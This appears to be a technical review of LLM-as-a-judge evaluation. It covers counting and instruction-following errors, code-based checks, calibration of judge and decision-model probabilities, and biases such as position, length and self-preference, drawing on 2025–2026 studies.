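Counting is a common source of errors. Language models process tokens, which don't match words or letters one to one. Su and colleagues observed that GPT-4.1 tended to estimate an answer's word count instead of counting. An estimate is enough to distinguish 100 words from 500, but not 495 from 505.

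Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found that judges did better on requirements about numbers and format than on those about style or social situation. The difference may come from the tasks and the models. Counting five bullet points is much easier than counting 500 words, and many of Wen and colleagues' judges reasoned before answering. Turning off reasoning in one judge, GLM-4.6, lowered its τ from 0.422 to 0.284.

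Conditional instructions add a step to the judge's task. If the shop's prompt says, "If the order is more than a week late, offer a voucher; otherwise do not mention vouchers," the judge must first work out how late the order is and then apply the right half of the rule. Wen and colleagues found that judges did worse on conditional requirements and chains of tasks than on single requirements or simple lists. If a careless checklist contains only the question "Does the reply offer a voucher?", a correct reply about an order that is two days late will fail.

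Judges can also favor the wrong response when two instructions conflict. A chatbot operator's system prompt normally takes priority over a user's message, so if the system prompt requires English and the user asks for Spanish, the correct reply is in English. Wen and colleagues tested judges on a set of prompts with many such conflicts, and most judges that compared whole responses tended to rank those that obeyed the user higher. DeepSeek V3.2 had a τ of −0.474, meaning it usually ranked the responses in the wrong order, and the best result, from GPT-5 mini, was only 0.211. A checklist that includes only the instruction with priority avoids the problem, because the judge no longer has to resolve the conflict.

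Omissions are hard to notice because they leave no text to check. A request to "include every decision from the meeting" looks satisfied if the summary clearly lists four decisions, even if there were five. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on medical notes that a model writes from consultation transcripts. They removed, added or altered one fact in accurate notes, then checked whether eight judge designs scored the flawed note below the original. The judges did so in 79% to 94% of cases for additions and alterations, but in only 50% to 63% for omissions, where 50% is chance.

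Rewording the question and taking votes changed how often the judges raised a flag, but the judges still didn't detect omissions well enough to be useful. Detection improved when the judge listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, instead of searching for whatever was missing. The better of two versions of this method caught 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones. It was especially likely to miss an omission when the note stated the missing fact under another heading. The weakness may be specific to models, since Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

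It is harder to judge whether instructions were followed when the record is long. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three LLM judges with human annotators on records of coding agents' work. The judges agreed strongly with the annotators on narrower checks, such as whether an agent had exhausted its resources, but struggled to decide whether it had followed its instructions. To decide that, a judge must track every action through a long log and work out whether the combined result meets the task's requirements.

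### Sending checkable instructions to code

The obvious remedy for counting errors is to let a program do the counting. Su and colleagues automated this for prompts that nobody has split up in advance:

1. A language model lists the requirements and writes a logical formula for how they combine, including any conditions.
2. It classifies each requirement as one that code can check or one that needs judgment.
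3. It writes and runs a short program for each checkable requirement, and sends the others to a judge one at a time.
4. A logic solver combines the results into a verdict.

The paper tests the method on 820 English writing tasks, where 391 outputs followed the prompt and 429 broke at least one requirement. The table gives the error rates when GPT-4.1 filled every role, calculated from the paper's counts.

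| Method | Violating outputs passed | Compliant outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict, plain prompt | 81% | 1% |
| One verdict, automatically optimized prompt | 10% | 44% |
| Separate requirements, all judged | 19% | 13% |
| Separate requirements, code where possible | 5% | 5% |

The plain judge passed almost everything. The optimized prompt mainly made it stricter, so it rejected nearly half of the good outputs. Splitting up the requirements gave much of the improvement, and adding code checks further reduced both the bad outputs passed and the good outputs rejected. The F1 score rose from 69.1% with the plain judge to 94.8%. The tasks suited the method, since every prompt had at least one requirement that code could check and the judged requirements covered only tone and topic.

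The method also needs a capable model. With GPT-4o-mini, the F1 score was 66.6% for the plain judge but only 37.3% for the full method. GPT-4o-mini misclassified requirements in 508 of the 820 tasks, and in some cases it wrote a program that searched for the word "education" to decide whether a text was about education. In all 23 cases where the full method passed a violating output with GPT-4.1, the model had altered the text while copying it into the checking program, and the altered version met the requirements. Ordinary software can prevent this by passing the original text to the program.

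Even a correctly written program can check the wrong text. Wen and colleagues give the example of a request for ten titles of no more than eight words each, where the program must first find the titles in the response. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a checker that counted eight sentences in a response with five sentences and a block of computer code, because it treated the periods in the code as sentence endings.

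Other languages need their own rules. Chinese, for instance, doesn't put spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces counts a whole sentence as one word. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) notes that most benchmarks with code-checked instructions still center on English.

A program can't reliably check some requirements that look easy to check. In the late-order example, a program could enforce the ban on promising a delivery date by searching for the names of days. It would catch "by Friday" but miss "before the weekend", and it would wrongly reject "We cannot say whether it will arrive by Friday."

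## How does a judge's verdict become a probability, and is that probability calibrated?

If a judge answers only "yes" or "no", a developer can't tell its confident verdicts from its doubtful ones. Suppose a judge must check the chatbot's claim that refunds arrive within five days against the shop's returns policy, which doesn't support it. A developer can get a number from this judge in four ways.

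The simplest method is to have the judge write the number, as a grade or as a probability. This requires only the judge's text output, but judges tend to use a few high values, as models do when they state confidence in their own answers. Coarse grades also produce ties. When Subramanian had four LLM judges grade 16 answers to the same question from 1 to 6, an average of 10 to 15 answers shared the top grade, depending on the judge. On a scale from 1 to 100, only 2 to 4 did.

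If logprobs are available, the developer can instead read the probability of the verdict token, as P(True) does for a model's own answer. If the judge reasons before giving its verdict, this probability tends to be near 1, which makes it less informative.

G-Eval, a method from 2023, applies this reading to grades. It takes the mean of the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities:

score = Σ p(s) × s

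If the judge assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to grades 3, 4 and 5, the weighted mean score is 0.6 + 2.8 + 0.5 = 3.9. Another answer might score 4.2 even though the judge would write "4" for both, so the weighted mean breaks ties.

But 3.9 is not the probability that the answer is right, and neither is 0.725, which is the same average rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1. A second judge that gives grade 5 a probability of 0.725 and grade 1 a probability of 0.275 also averages 3.9. The first judge puts most of its probability on the answer being good, while the second splits it between excellent and terrible. If a grade of 4 or more counts as a pass, the probability of a pass is 0.8 for the first judge and 0.725 for the second. Even these probabilities only describe which grade the judge is likely to give.

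The last way is to ask the judge several times and use the share of verdicts that agree. For a judge that answers immediately, this estimates the probability of the verdict token. The estimate is rough. If that probability is 0.8, ten repetitions will give a share of 0.6 or less about one time in eight. For a judge that reasons first, repetition shows how often different chains of reasoning reach the same verdict, which the verdict token's probability can't show.

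A judge can repeat the same wrong verdict, so agreement among repetitions measures stability, not accuracy. Subramanian sent 50 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a test of whether judges recognize the correct answer, to a model called Jev twice. Jev gave the same verdict both times for every pair, but its accuracy on the benchmark is 82%.

### What a decision model returns

*Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) announced TypeSafe's Jev, the first decision model, in September. A caller sends text, a question and the permitted answers, and Jev returns a probability for each answer without generating text. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) defines the confidence of such a model as the highest of these probabilities. The question can be yes-or-no, a choice among named options or a grade on a scale. For a grade, Jev returns the expected level, the same weighted mean as in G-Eval.

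Jev writes no text, so it can't invent a quotation, but it can give a high probability to a wrong verdict. Almeida's statement that it "can't hallucinate" therefore doesn't mean that its verdicts are always right. According to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), its probabilities have only two decimal places and run from 0.01 to 1.00, so a caller can't tell a one-in-300 chance of error from a one-in-3,000 chance.

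### Training for honest probabilities

TypeSafe calls its training method "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions". *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) notes that the company has published neither a formal objective nor calibration results. Developers of open decision models have had to work out their own methods, mostly using proper scoring rules. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) defines a scoring rule as proper if reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if any other report has a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper.

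*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes an open version of the method in which the model picks an answer at random according to its own probabilities and receives

reward = c − p

where p is the probability it gave that answer, and c is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Training raises the probability of answers that earn positive rewards and lowers it for those that earn negative ones.

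Suppose "supported" is the right verdict for 80% of claims of a certain kind, and the model gives it a probability of 0.9. Each time the model picks "supported", it gains 0.1 if the verdict is right, which happens 80% of the time, and loses 0.9 if it is wrong. The average reward is −0.1, so training lowers the probability. If the probability were 0.7, the average reward would be +0.1, and training would raise the probability. The average reward is zero only when the probability is 0.8, the true frequency.

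The ordinary reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has no such balance point, so training keeps pushing the probability toward 1.

If the developer already has the correct answers, the model can learn directly from a proper scoring rule, without needing to pick at random. One such rule is cross-entropy, the loss that language models minimize when they learn to predict text. For grades, the open model Laya also uses a rule that penalizes probability placed on levels far from the correct one, so mistaking a 5 for a 1 is penalized more than mistaking it for a 4, according to *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026).

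### Reading an ordinary model the same way

An ordinary language model can act as a decision model without any new training. Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Releasing the Inner Jev*, label the options A, B, C and so on, run the model once on the prompt, and apply softmax to the logits of those letters alone. *General Decision Models* (2026) uses the same method. Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, number the options instead and also find that unmodified models work well.

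Geuter and colleagues tested this on 2,352 questions, using a score that combines accuracy and calibration. Gemma 4 31B scored 79.6 without fine-tuning and 89.0 after training on 261,561 decisions, compared with 80.1 for Jev. Some of the trained model's lead may come from overlap, because the same code generated part of the training data and about a quarter of the test. On public datasets, the trained models were only comparable to Jev.

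The untrained readings can be badly calibrated. Subramanian read a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model this way and found an ECE of 0.204 on pairs of answers, compared with 0.058 for Kev-4B, a decision model trained from the same base.

In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) found a larger improvement. The task was to pick the legal holding that a court had cited, or "none of these" when the right one was missing. Qwen3 8B's ECE fell from 0.504 to 0.025 after training on Jev's probabilities for 10,000 questions, with no human labels. Its accuracy rose from 43.6% to 63.8%, almost exactly the same as Jev's.

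A developer should also check whether the software changes the probabilities before returning them. For yes-or-no questions, Geuter and colleagues' released code moves any probability between 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.199 or 0.801, whichever is nearer. If the model is almost undecided, at 0.55, the code returns 0.801. It may do this because a popular leaderboard treats probabilities in that range as declining to answer. A user who wants calibrated probabilities should turn this step off.

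### How well do decision models find errors?

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of decision models on confidence in single answers. The test covered 9,852 items from six datasets, sorted into five kinds of error. Each judge received a response, the definition of one kind of error and, where it applied, the instruction or source, and judged whether the response contained that kind of error.

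The five decision models were Jev, Liquid AI's d1, Cloudflare's Clef, Perplexity's Decider and a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna that returns only decisions. GPT-6 Sol, a general model included for comparison, wrote a verdict and its own probabilities without an explanation. The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty responses caught and the share of sound responses passed. Random guessing would score 50%.

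| Kind of error | Jev | d1 | Clef | Perplexity | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 75.0% | 67.8% | 72.1% | 78.9% | 77.8% | 81.6% |
| Invents facts or overclaims | 80.7% | 70.5% | 71.2% | 79.9% | 82.7% | 82.0% |
| Conflicts with or goes beyond the source | 82.5% | 75.8% | 68.2% | 82.7% | 64.0% | 82.7% |
| Contradicts itself | 69.0% | 58.5% | 61.3% | 73.3% | 67.0% | 77.1% |
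| Breaks an instruction | 61.8% | 62.5% | 64.5% | 71.1% | 54.2% | 78.9% |

The best decision model roughly matched GPT-6 Sol on invented facts and source conflicts. It fell behind on self-contradictions and instructions, where a judge has to compare distant parts of a text or check several requirements.

Perplexity's model and GPT-6 Sol tied on source conflicts but tended to make different errors. Perplexity's model missed 31.5% of the faulty responses and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the sound ones. GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. With 943 faulty and 1,732 sound responses, about 92% of the Perplexity model's flags were right, compared with 64% of GPT-6 Sol's. A company that has staff to review flagged answers might prefer GPT-6 Sol, while one that blocks them automatically might prefer the Perplexity model.

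The tie also depends on which model wrote the responses. The Perplexity model had a balanced accuracy of 85% on responses from Llama 2 models, against 78% for GPT-6 Sol. On responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, its balanced accuracy was 54%, barely above chance, while GPT-6 Sol's was 80%. Stronger models may make fewer and subtler errors. The Perplexity model missed 43% of the responses with one unsupported passage but only 4% of those with three or more. A developer checking the output of a current model therefore can't count on the 82.7%.

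The decision models were cheaper and faster than GPT-6 Sol. Judging all 9,852 items cost $0.21 with the Perplexity model, $0.54 with Jev and $30.80 with GPT-6 Sol. The decision models averaged 0.3 to 0.5 seconds per item, and GPT-6 Sol averaged 2.1 seconds.

### How much does their confidence mean?

All five decision models were overconfident on average. The ECE was between 0.083 and 0.136 for Jev, d1, Clef and the Perplexity model, 0.157 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.187 for GPT-6 Luna. The next table gives the results averaged over the decision models. Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, and AUROC measures how well confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones.

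| Kind of error | Overconfidence | ECE | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 0.07 | 0.103 | 0.70 |
| Invents facts or overclaims | 0.08 | 0.134 | 0.75 |
| Conflicts with or goes beyond the source | 0.07 | 0.093 | 0.74 |
| Contradicts itself | 0.13 | 0.136 | 0.70 |
| Breaks an instruction | 0.14 | 0.145 | 0.64 |

Confidence was least informative on instructions, where developers most needed help spotting wrong verdicts because the verdicts were also among the least accurate.

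GPT-6 Sol made 69% of its errors at a confidence of 0.9 or above, but 88% of its verdicts were that confident. The other 12% of verdicts contained 31% of the errors, so they were wrong about three times as often as the confident ones. Still, a developer who reviewed only the verdicts below 0.9 would miss most of the errors. Clef made only 10% of its errors at 0.9 or above, but only 25% of its verdicts were that confident.

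GPT-6 Sol wrote its probabilities as text, while the decision models returned theirs directly, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the method. GPT-6 Luna, which also returned its probabilities directly, had the worst ECE of all. At every confidence level from 0.55 to 0.95, fewer than half of its verdicts on source conflicts were right.

Liu and colleagues also tested cascades, in which the most accurate decision model passes the cases it is least confident about to a second model, which can pass some on to a third. On the first three kinds of error, cascades reached 82.2%, 84.6% and 84.6%. These scores are 1.9 to 3.3 points above the best single decision model and 0.6 to 2.6 points above GPT-6 Sol, at 1% to 3% of GPT-6 Sol's cost.

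The researchers used the same items to choose how many verdicts to pass on and to score the cascades. When they chose on separate items, the cascades still beat the best single decision model, but their lead over GPT-6 Sol was no longer statistically significant. Cascades gave no gain on self-contradictions and only 0.7 points on instructions. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) sends Jev's uncertain verdicts to an LLM instead, and a later section covers such rules.

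### Why calibration changes with the task

Subramanian reports a much better result for Jev, an ECE of 0.019, when it had to pick the better of two answers. The four LLM judges had ECEs from 0.038 to 0.087, and the most accurate, Claude Opus 5.5, was the worst calibrated. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Jev on yes-or-no criteria for students' chemistry answers and chatbots' health advice. The table lists Jev's results.

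| Task | ECE |
|---|---|
| Picking the better of two answers (Subramanian) | 0.019 |
| Picking a legal holding or "none" (Demir) | 0.056 |
| Checking yes-or-no criteria (Rao and Callison-Burch) | 0.056–0.096 |
| Finding five kinds of error (Liu and colleagues) | 0.083–0.136, the range for four models including Jev |

Liu and colleagues used Jev 1.13 and Subramanian used 1.14, so the newer version may explain part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because Demir also used 1.14 and found an ECE almost three times as high as Subramanian's.

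One likely reason is the base rate, the share of answers that are faulty. Suppose a judge sees evidence that is four times as likely to appear in a faulty answer as in a sound one. If half of all answers are faulty, the odds that this one is faulty are 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. If only one answer in ten is faulty, the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 9, a probability of 0.31. A judge that learned to report 0.8 when half the answers were faulty will be badly overconfident when only one in ten is.

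Base rates differed widely across Liu and colleagues' datasets. About 10% of responses were faulty in one of the two factual-contradiction sets, compared with 70% in the instruction set. Subramanian's pairs avoid this variation. Each pair has one better answer and the judges saw each pair in both orders, so the first answer is better exactly half the time.

Comparing two answers also avoids the question of how strict to be. A judge that rates a single response must decide how serious a flaw makes it unacceptable, and the people who wrote the labels may have used a different threshold. In a comparison, the judge applies the same strictness to both answers, so its effect mostly cancels out.

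Some of the difference comes from how ECE was calculated. Subramanian pooled all the pairwise benchmarks before computing ECE. If Jev is overconfident by 0.05 on one benchmark and underconfident by 0.05 on another of the same size, with similar confidence on both, the gaps cancel and the pooled ECE is near 0. Liu and colleagues computed ECE for each dataset and then averaged the results, which prevents cancellation between datasets. A developer will use the judge on one task, so the ECE for each dataset is the better guide.

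A model that is well calibrated on one task may be poorly calibrated on another. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Clef made the smallest share of its errors at high confidence, but in Subramanian's tests it had the highest ECE of the 14 decision models, at 0.132. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in the decision models' overconfidence, and the choice of model explained 15%.

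With labeled answers from the task at hand, a developer can correct a judge's probability p by fitting two numbers, a and b:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

The corrected probability is p′. When b is below 1, it pulls overconfident scores toward 0.5. The term a shifts all the scores up or down to correct for the base rate or the judge's strictness. Liu and colleagues fitted this formula to measure overconfidence. GPT-6 Sol's median b was 0.36, which would turn a stated 0.95 into 0.74 if a were 0. For Jev, d1 and the Perplexity model, b was between 0.54 and 0.58.

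Changing the temperature adjusts only b, so a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5. Correcting a judge that is too strict requires changing a. GPT-6 Luna, for example, was too strict on source conflicts, where it flagged 70% of the sound responses.

### Confident errors that judges share

Recalibration doesn't change how the verdicts on a task are ranked. Rao and Callison-Burch tested how well Jev's confidence ranked its verdicts when the task was to choose a grade. On six sets of graded items, the AUROC was 0.57 to 0.70. On a seventh, essays by English learners, the AUROC was 0.49, and Jev's grade matched the human one only 13.4% of the time. Human raters gave one of the top two grades in 36.3% of cases, while Jev and the LLM judges almost never did.

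A second judge often repeats the first judge's most confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets and compared them with the grades three cheap LLM judges gave the same items. The LLM judge gave the same wrong grade in 242 of 252 cases (96%), compared with about 50% expected if the judges made their errors independently. For the Perplexity model's confident errors, the LLM judges gave the same wrong grade in 86.5% of cases, compared with an expected 47.9%. A developer who treats agreement between Jev and an LLM as strong confirmation would therefore be most misled by the errors Jev is surest of.

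Some of the verdicts counted as errors may have been reasonable. Of the 72 confident mistakes on sets with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. The label was the average grade, rounded to the nearest level, so a judge could be marked wrong even when it gave the same grade as one of the raters. The judges also used the researchers' own wording of the criteria, while the raters used the original instructions, which may have set a more generous standard.

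## What changes a judge's score when the quality of the answer has not changed?

LLM judges became popular partly because of MT-Bench, a set of test conversations that Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023. People and LLM judges each chose the better of two answers, and GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. The same study described judges' biases toward answers in a particular position, longer answers and their own answers.

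Newer judges get similar results. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges with reasoning switched off. The judges matched 79% to 85% of MT-Bench's human choices, excluding human ties, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it, because 85% agreement on an even two-way choice gives a kappa of 0.70. The rest probably comes from the ties that the percentages leave out.

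To isolate a bias in a judge, researchers change something that shouldn't affect the verdict and check whether the verdict changes. They need this test because a judge's agreement with people doesn't show what the verdict depends on.

### The order of the answers

The standard test is to show a judge the same two answers twice, in opposite orders. If it picks the answer shown first both times, it has chosen a different answer each time.

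Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of similar length for 200 science articles. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the summaries changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs. The table shows how often each judge picked the summary shown first in both orders, and how often it picked the one shown second in both.

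| Judge | Article before summaries: first / second | Article after summaries: first / second |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% / 17% | 10% / 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15% / 12% | 8% / 40% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19% / 6% | 11% / 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 52% / 1% | 7% / 26% |

The judges usually favored the summary next to the article, so the direction of position bias depends on the prompt as well as the model. It also varies between tasks. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. When it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it picked whichever summary came second both times in 273 pairs, and whichever came first both times in 27.

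A judge can have almost no average preference for a position and still be very sensitive to order. When the article came after the summaries, GPT-OSS-120B picked the first summary in 49.5% of all calls, yet its verdict depended on the order in 24% of pairs. Norman and colleagues' main measure of order bias is how far the rate of picking the first option is from 50%, which can be low even when reversals are frequent. It was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. They also counted how often swapping the order reversed the verdict, and found a median of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Among decision models, Subramanian found reversal rates on JudgeBench of 8% to 13% for the strongest and 39% for Kev-4B.

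The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. This doubles the number of judgments and leaves some pairs without a winner, but the remaining verdicts rarely contradict each other. Zarei and colleagues looked at sets of three summaries in which every pair had a consistent winner, and at most 1.7% of these sets contained a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. For one judge, however, only 117 of 800 sets had a consistent winner for every pair.

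Allowing ties did not help on its own. When the article came first, DeepSeek V3.1 called a tie in only one of 1,200 pairs, but its rate of order disagreement rose from 53% to 70%. A more elaborate method had the judge analyze each summary separately, then compare the two on four qualities, with ties allowed. This lowered disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with judging the four qualities without the analysis or ties.

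That baseline exaggerates the method's improvement, because judging the qualities separately had increased disagreement in seven of eight settings. The full method still did better than the original forced choice in seven of eight. But the judges called a tie in both orders in 51% to 67% of comparisons and named a consistent winner in only 9% to 29%, so a developer often can't use the method to choose between two summaries.

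### Length and elaborate style

Before Zarei and colleagues controlled for length, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. That share fell to 57% after they had a program count each summary's words and send it back for revision until it was within 10% of a target length. Some of the original preference for longer summaries was probably justified, since one model's first drafts were typically less than a quarter of the requested length.

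In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 clinical questions from physicians, then each ranked all eight answers to each question. Answers twice as long tended to rank 1.3 places higher, after controlling for which model wrote them. But Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict on MT-Bench, and concluded that length bias has become small. Neither result isolates the effect of length, because the longer answers may also have differed in quality.

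A better test uses pairs in which the wrong answer is more elaborate. Subramanian found that GPT-5.6 without reasoning lost 11.3 percentage points of accuracy on such pairs from the RM-Bench benchmark. Jev lost 12.9 points and the other decision models lost 15.0 to 33.1. Ansari and colleagues also cite an experiment in which some judges still gave long medical answers high scores after the researchers matched the answers with unrelated questions.

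A specific rubric can help. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), judges that graded against a rubric gave long answers no advantage.

Giving a judge a reference answer can raise or lower its accuracy. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write one short reference answer per question and asked the decision models whether each answer's conclusion agreed with the reference. Jev's accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 82.3% to 91.4%. On RewardBench 2, where a judge picks the best of four answers, Jev's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 75.4%, although several weaker models improved. A reference probably helps most when a question has one right answer. These figures measure overall accuracy, so they don't show how much of the style bias a reference removes.

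Text inside the graded answer can also sway a judge, and models differ widely in how susceptible they are.

### Does a judge favor its own answers?

In Ansari and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers. But the other judges also ranked those answers very highly, so its preference may have been mostly deserved. A measure of self-preference therefore has to control for answer quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), for example, compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate reference judgments of the same answers.

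Ansari and colleagues instead keep the answer fixed and change the judge. They compare the rank a judge gives its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges give it. The judges are not told who wrote each answer. The table shows six of the eight judges, and 1 is the best rank. The ranks are calculated from the paper's win rates and differences.

| Judge | Rank from the judge itself | Rank from the other judges | Difference |
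|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.74 | 4.68 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.44 | 3.66 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.84 | 4.08 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.04 | 2.01 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.81 | 4.46 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.68 | 7.00 | 0.32 |

All eight judges favored their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. They ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, although that figure includes their own answers. The self-preference was smaller in simulated patient consultations, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

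We can't tell from these results which judge was right, because physicians had not finished reviewing the answers. The results may also have an explanation other than favoritism. A judge uses the same knowledge to grade as it does to answer, so it may give a higher score to any answer that matches the advice it would give, whoever wrote it.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies counted ordinary errors as self-preference. Those studies measured how often a judge preferred its own wrong answer to another model's right one. But a judge that can't solve the question may be guessing, in which case it will pick its own answer half the time. As a control, the researchers replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question.

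On exam questions, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers a 65% chance of being the better one, compared with 42% for other models' wrong answers, which served as the control. Only the 23-point difference counts as self-preference. Across all the tests, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference measured by the older method. The remaining self-preference was often largest in the bigger models. Most of the models were released in 2024 or earlier, so the 89.6% figure may not apply to current judges.

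*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured how often a judge passed a requirement that an answer had failed, using requirements that a program can check. In a coding benchmark, GPT-5 made this mistake 20 times as often with its own code as with code from unrelated models. But 97% of its verdicts were right, and a strong model's bugs may be harder to spot than a weak model's.

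On IFEval's writing instructions, 11 of 12 judges made this mistake more often with their own answers, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. Self-preference was worse when judges compared two answers than when they checked requirements. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

Several studies found no self-preference. With a rubric, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave slightly higher scores to Sonnet's answers in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*. Zarei and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B rated its own summaries about the same as other judges did. Selvam and Ghosh found no clear leniency when judges checked their own answers against a source.

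A judge's bias toward its own answers may be strongest when it can't easily check an answer. General criteria don't solve this problem. When Ansari and colleagues removed their five criteria, which included accuracy and completeness, the average self-preference was 1.26 places, almost the same as before.

Hiding who wrote each answer doesn't remove the bias. Ansari and colleagues found a difference of 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that labelling an answer "self" raised its score and labelling it "other" lowered it, regardless of the true source. When they removed the labels and controlled for quality, self-preference disappeared. One precaution is to omit these labels and use a judge from a model family that wrote none of the answers.

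### Rubric wording and the choice of scale

Small changes to a prompt can change many of a judge's verdicts. Zarei and colleagues gave judges two prompts that differed only in whether they allowed ties. Even when a judge picked a winner under both prompts, it picked a different one 10% to 24% of the time.

Most of the changes may affect close cases. Ansari and colleagues' judges preferred the same answer in a pair with and without the five criteria 91.5% of the time, and they picked the same top answer 87.1% of the time. But they ranked all eight answers in the same order in only 16.1% of cases.

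Switching from points to rankings can reverse a conclusion about whether a judge favors its own answers. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other judges did, but it ranked them 2.22 places higher, probably because it scores every model strictly. A developer therefore can't directly compare one judge's points with another's. Rankings avoid this problem but require several answers to the same question.

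*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests whether a judge favors a grade because of its place in the rubric's list. It uses scales with 2 to 9 grades and rotates the list so that every grade appears equally often in each position. Averaging the scores balances out a preference for one position, much as swapping the order of two answers does.

### Variation between identical runs

A judge can change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same. Zarei and colleagues sent identical prompts three times. GPT-4o-mini changed about 2% of its verdicts and DeepSeek V3.1 about 4%, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120B changed 11% to 15%. For these last two, most of the apparent effect of the prompt's wording may therefore be ordinary variation between runs. Wording does affect GPT-4o-mini, which changed 24% of its verdicts when the prompt was reworded.

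Lowering the temperature reduces this variation, but several current APIs no longer allow it. A developer can instead repeat the call and take a majority vote, which works only if the judge has a stable preference. Suppose a judge always gives the same verdict on 76% of pairs and chooses at random on the rest. Two runs will differ on 12% of all pairs. More runs will show the developer which pairs the judge decides at random, but they won't reveal a better answer for those pairs.

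Averages vary less than individual verdicts. In the repeated runs, each judge's overall rate of order reversals changed by at most 5.7 points. But a stable judge can still be biased. Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992 across identical runs, where 1 is perfect, yet it had the strongest order bias of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested.

### Why a panel may add little

In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed using panels of smaller, diverse models as judges and reported that the panels outperformed a single large judge. A panel can cancel biases that its members don't share. In Pombal and colleagues' IFEval test, a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

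A panel of judges can't correct errors that all its members make. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. Now suppose all three judges get the same 15% of answers wrong, and their other errors are independent. Each judge is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is right only about 84% of the time. Adding more judges of the same kind can't raise this above 85%.

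Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this effect with nine judges from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human labels. The number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, n is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. At this correlation, no panel of any size could be worth more than 2.6 votes.

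On the first dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But a developer without labels doesn't know which judge is best, and on the first dataset the panel was a better choice than a judge picked at random, since the average member was right 67.5% of the time. That dataset includes many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the errors the judges share may be reasonable readings of those sentences.

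Another option is to choose a different panel of judges for each answer. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Jury-on-Demand. For each of ten judges, the method trains a small model to predict whether that judge's score will be close to a human's, using features such as the text's length, readability and topic. It then selects the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, weighted by that reliability.

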